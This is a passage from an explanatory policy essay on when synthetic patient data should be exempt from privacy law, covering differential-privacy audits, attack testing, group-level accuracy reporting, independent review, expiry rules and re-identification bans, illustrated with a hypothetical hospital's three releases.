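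Software can have bugs, so an exemption should also require an audit. Desfontaines explains that differential privacy sets an upper limit on the risk, while an audit finds a lower limit. In one method from PDPC's guide, the auditor picks the most sensitive outliers, includes each with a 50% chance, runs the generator, and tries to guess which ones it used. The success rate gives a minimum value for epsilon. If the hospital claims an epsilon of 1 and the audit finds that it is at least 3, the software doesn't provide the promised guarantee. If the audit finds only that epsilon is at least 0.2, it has found no fault, but a weak attack could give the same result even if the software were faulty.

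### Accuracy and fairness by group

In its guide, PDPC suggests training two identical models, one on synthetic records and one on the real source data, then testing both on real records held back from training. PDPC does not ask for separate results by group. Adding them would be a small extension, and the findings on bias suggest it would catch problems that may not show up in an overall score.

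The results would be imprecise for small groups. If a model is right for 64 of the 80 test patients from the small ethnic group, its accuracy for that group is 80%, give or take about 9 percentage points. The hospital should publish that margin, and for still smaller groups it should say that it can't tell how accurate the model is.

Fairness should not be a condition of a privacy exemption. A file can describe a group inaccurately and still protect the privacy of everyone in it, and treating that file as personal data wouldn't make it more accurate. The hospital also can't foresee every model people will train on the file. It would be better to require the hospital to publish the group results as a warning to users, and leave the duty to test a finished model with whoever uses it to make decisions. Any relief from bias duties would need evidence from tests of that finished model on real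 people.

### Outside review

Self-assessment costs little, but the data holder has an interest in passing. IQVIA's two reassuring assessments came from a company in its own group. PDPC accepts that a holder may have to rely on its vendor to test the data, and suggests that the contract may require the vendor to give assurances about its controls. Those assurances aren't independent evidence, because the vendor sold the generator.

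Outside experts are expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, says that HIPAA's expert route preserves more of the data's value than its checklist but costs far more. A hired expert may also favor the client to win repeat business. Publishing the test results would help guard against this, because other researchers could then challenge them.

Reviewers could save money by examining a vendor's software once for all its customers. They would still need a short test of each dataset, because the same generator can leak personal information from one dataset but not another. If the software guarantees differential privacy, a single thorough review of it would cover most of what reviewers need to check, because that guarantee holds for any dataset.

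### Expiry and withdrawal

PDPC recommends periodic reviews, especially of public files, because re-identification gets easier over time. The EDPB, however, doesn't expect holders to repeat an assessment that found their data anonymous under the 2014 opinion of its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party.

A fixed expiry date would force holders to reassess their datasets. This matters because new attacks can emerge after a release, as when researchers published the attack on Avatar after hospitals had already released patients' data. But an expiry date also creates uncertainty. Researchers need a stable file so that others can check their results, and companies may not invest in a product if its training data could lose its exemption.

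One compromise would be to let the exemption lapse for new disclosures after, say, three years unless the holder repeats the tests. A published attack on the same type of generator would trigger an earlier review. The three-year period is a judgment, not a figure drawn from a study. A release with a strong, verified guarantee of differential privacy could stay exempt for much longer, because the guarantee already covers future attacks. It would still need review if someone found a bug in the software.

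Since the hospital can't recall public copies, the law could attach duties to whatever someone recovers from them. Similarly, if a hospital identifies a patient in deidentified data it holds, HHS's HIPAA rules already protect that information again. A new law could apply the same rule to anyone who identifies a person in an exempt file.

### Three releases from one hospital

Suppose the hospital first needs records to test a new appointment system. For software testing, PDPC recommends reproducing the format, ranges and categories of the source data and paying less attention to statistical patterns. The hospital can therefore write a program that draws valid dates and diagnosis codes at random, without fitting the program to patient data. If the codes come from a published list and the age limits are round numbers, the output can't expose the porphyria patient.

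The law could presume that a synthetic file is safe once a reviewer confirms that the program generating it never reads patient records. If the testers want realistic patterns, such as patients who often miss appointments, the hospital has to fit a generator to real records, and the presumption should no longer apply. Keeping the file inside the hospital doesn't make it anonymous, and contractors may work on test systems with weaker security.

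Next, the hospital offers a synthetic file to university teams studying heart failure. The teams sign contracts, work on the hospital's server, and can't download the records or query the generator. Because the EDPB judges anonymity separately for each recipient, these controls count as evidence. It is reasonable to presume the file is safe here if it passes the membership and inference tests at the regulator's limits. Anyone with contrary evidence should be able to challenge that presumption, and the hospital should keep its duties on security and breaches.

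A project might still go ahead if its synthetic file didn't qualify for an exemption. HIPAA lets a hospital share real records for research as a "limited data set", with names and most other direct identifiers removed. The recipient must sign an agreement that sets out the permitted uses and forbids identifying or contacting patients. The records remain protected health information.

Finally, the hospital wants to put a file on its website. The EDPB cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a press release contained personal data. Because the release was meant for journalists, the Court had to consider what investigative journalists, who have better research skills than the average person, could find out. Someone with such skills could read the hospital's file too, and attackers could keep analyzing it for decades.

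An ordinary generator shouldn't get a presumption of safety for this release, even if every attack in the hospital's tests fails. Strong differential privacy for each patient, with audited software, could justify that presumption, but it would make the data less accurate. Suppose the file has 12 columns and the hospital adds noise to a table for each column and for 11 pairs of columns. With the simple method from the clinic example and an epsilon of 1, the noise in every count has a standard deviation of about 33, or 10% of the 320 patients in the small ethnic group. If 32 of those patients have heart failure, the typical noise is about as large as the count.

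Better generators add less noise, but a strong guarantee would still keep the porphyria patient's diagnosis from having much effect on the output. A hospital that needs rare diseases in its file should use controlled access or ask for a full review of the public version, with no presumption in its favor.

The division in the table below is a synthesis and not any regulator's rule. The last column shows which requirements have a published source.

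| Requirement | Software testing, no fitted generator | Vetted researchers | Open publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated recipients and attacker | Recipients only | Yes | Yes, including skilled strangers | Pilgram and colleagues, PDPC |
| Membership attacks on every patient | No | Yes | Yes | Pilgram and colleagues |
| Inference test on people inside and outside the source data | No | Yes | Yes | Pilgram and colleagues, PDPC |
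| Audited differential privacy for each patient | No | Optional | Yes, with a small epsilon | Synthesis |
| Published accuracy and fairness by group | No | Yes | Yes | Synthesis, extending PDPC's accuracy test |
| Independent review | Of the program | Of the generator, with a short test of the file | Of the generator and the file | Synthesis |
| Retesting | Only if the program changes | Every few years | After a new attack or software bug | Synthesis, based on PDPC's periodic reviews |

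### Whether a ban could replace the tests

A legislature could save data holders most of this work by making it illegal to re-identify anyone. The ban targets the harmful act, costs little, and leaves the data as accurate as before. It would also give patients some protection against attacks that the tests did not cover.

Existing laws mostly pair a ban on re-identification with a technical standard. Rijo describes California's conditions for holders of deidentified data, which are much like Utah's and include a public promise not to attempt re-identification. The data must also pass California's test of what someone could reasonably infer from them about a particular consumer. HIPAA's rules for limited data sets come closest to relying on a ban alone, but HIPAA still protects those records.

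A ban provides much of the protection needed for the vetted researchers' access, because the hospital knows who they are, can log what they do, and can cut them off. The hospital could reasonably accept a somewhat higher measured risk for that access. A ban does little to protect the public file. People who download it may be anonymous or live abroad, and a neighbor who recognizes the porphyria patient may not have attempted anything illegal. An insurer that used the file to raise someone's premium would probably not disclose how it inferred the diagnosis.

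A badly drafted ban on re-identification could make data less safe by stopping researchers from testing public files. California lets a business attempt re-identification to check whether its de-identification process works. A wider exception, covering independent researchers who report weaknesses to the data holder, would better suit a law that relies on attack tests.

### Small organizations and false assurance

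If the law doesn't require tests, many people won't run them. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite a review of 92 papers on synthetic data, of which 78 covered its use for privacy. Only 39 measured privacy, and 15 of those relied entirely on differential privacy or masking.

Requiring tests creates a different danger, because an official-looking pass from a cheap test may lead buyers to stop asking questions and holders to release riskier files than before. A certificate should therefore state which recipients and attacks it covers and when it expires. In PDPC's guide, GovTech uses distance scores only as a first check before it simulates attacks. A small organization could do the same and save money by skipping the attacks when the scores are terrible.

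Free software lowers the cost of testing. The library by Ward and colleagues runs 13 membership attacks without shadow models. A regulator or national statistics office could also test files for organizations that lack the staff.

Some organizations have too little data for any of this to work. If the eight-patient clinic held back a fifth of its records, it would have one or two people to test against, and a single false alarm would mean a false-alarm rate of at least 50%. Differential privacy would add so much noise that the clinic's counts would be useless. The clinic would do better to contribute its records, under the ordinary privacy rules, to a larger hospital's dataset, where patient 8 might be one of several people with porphyria.
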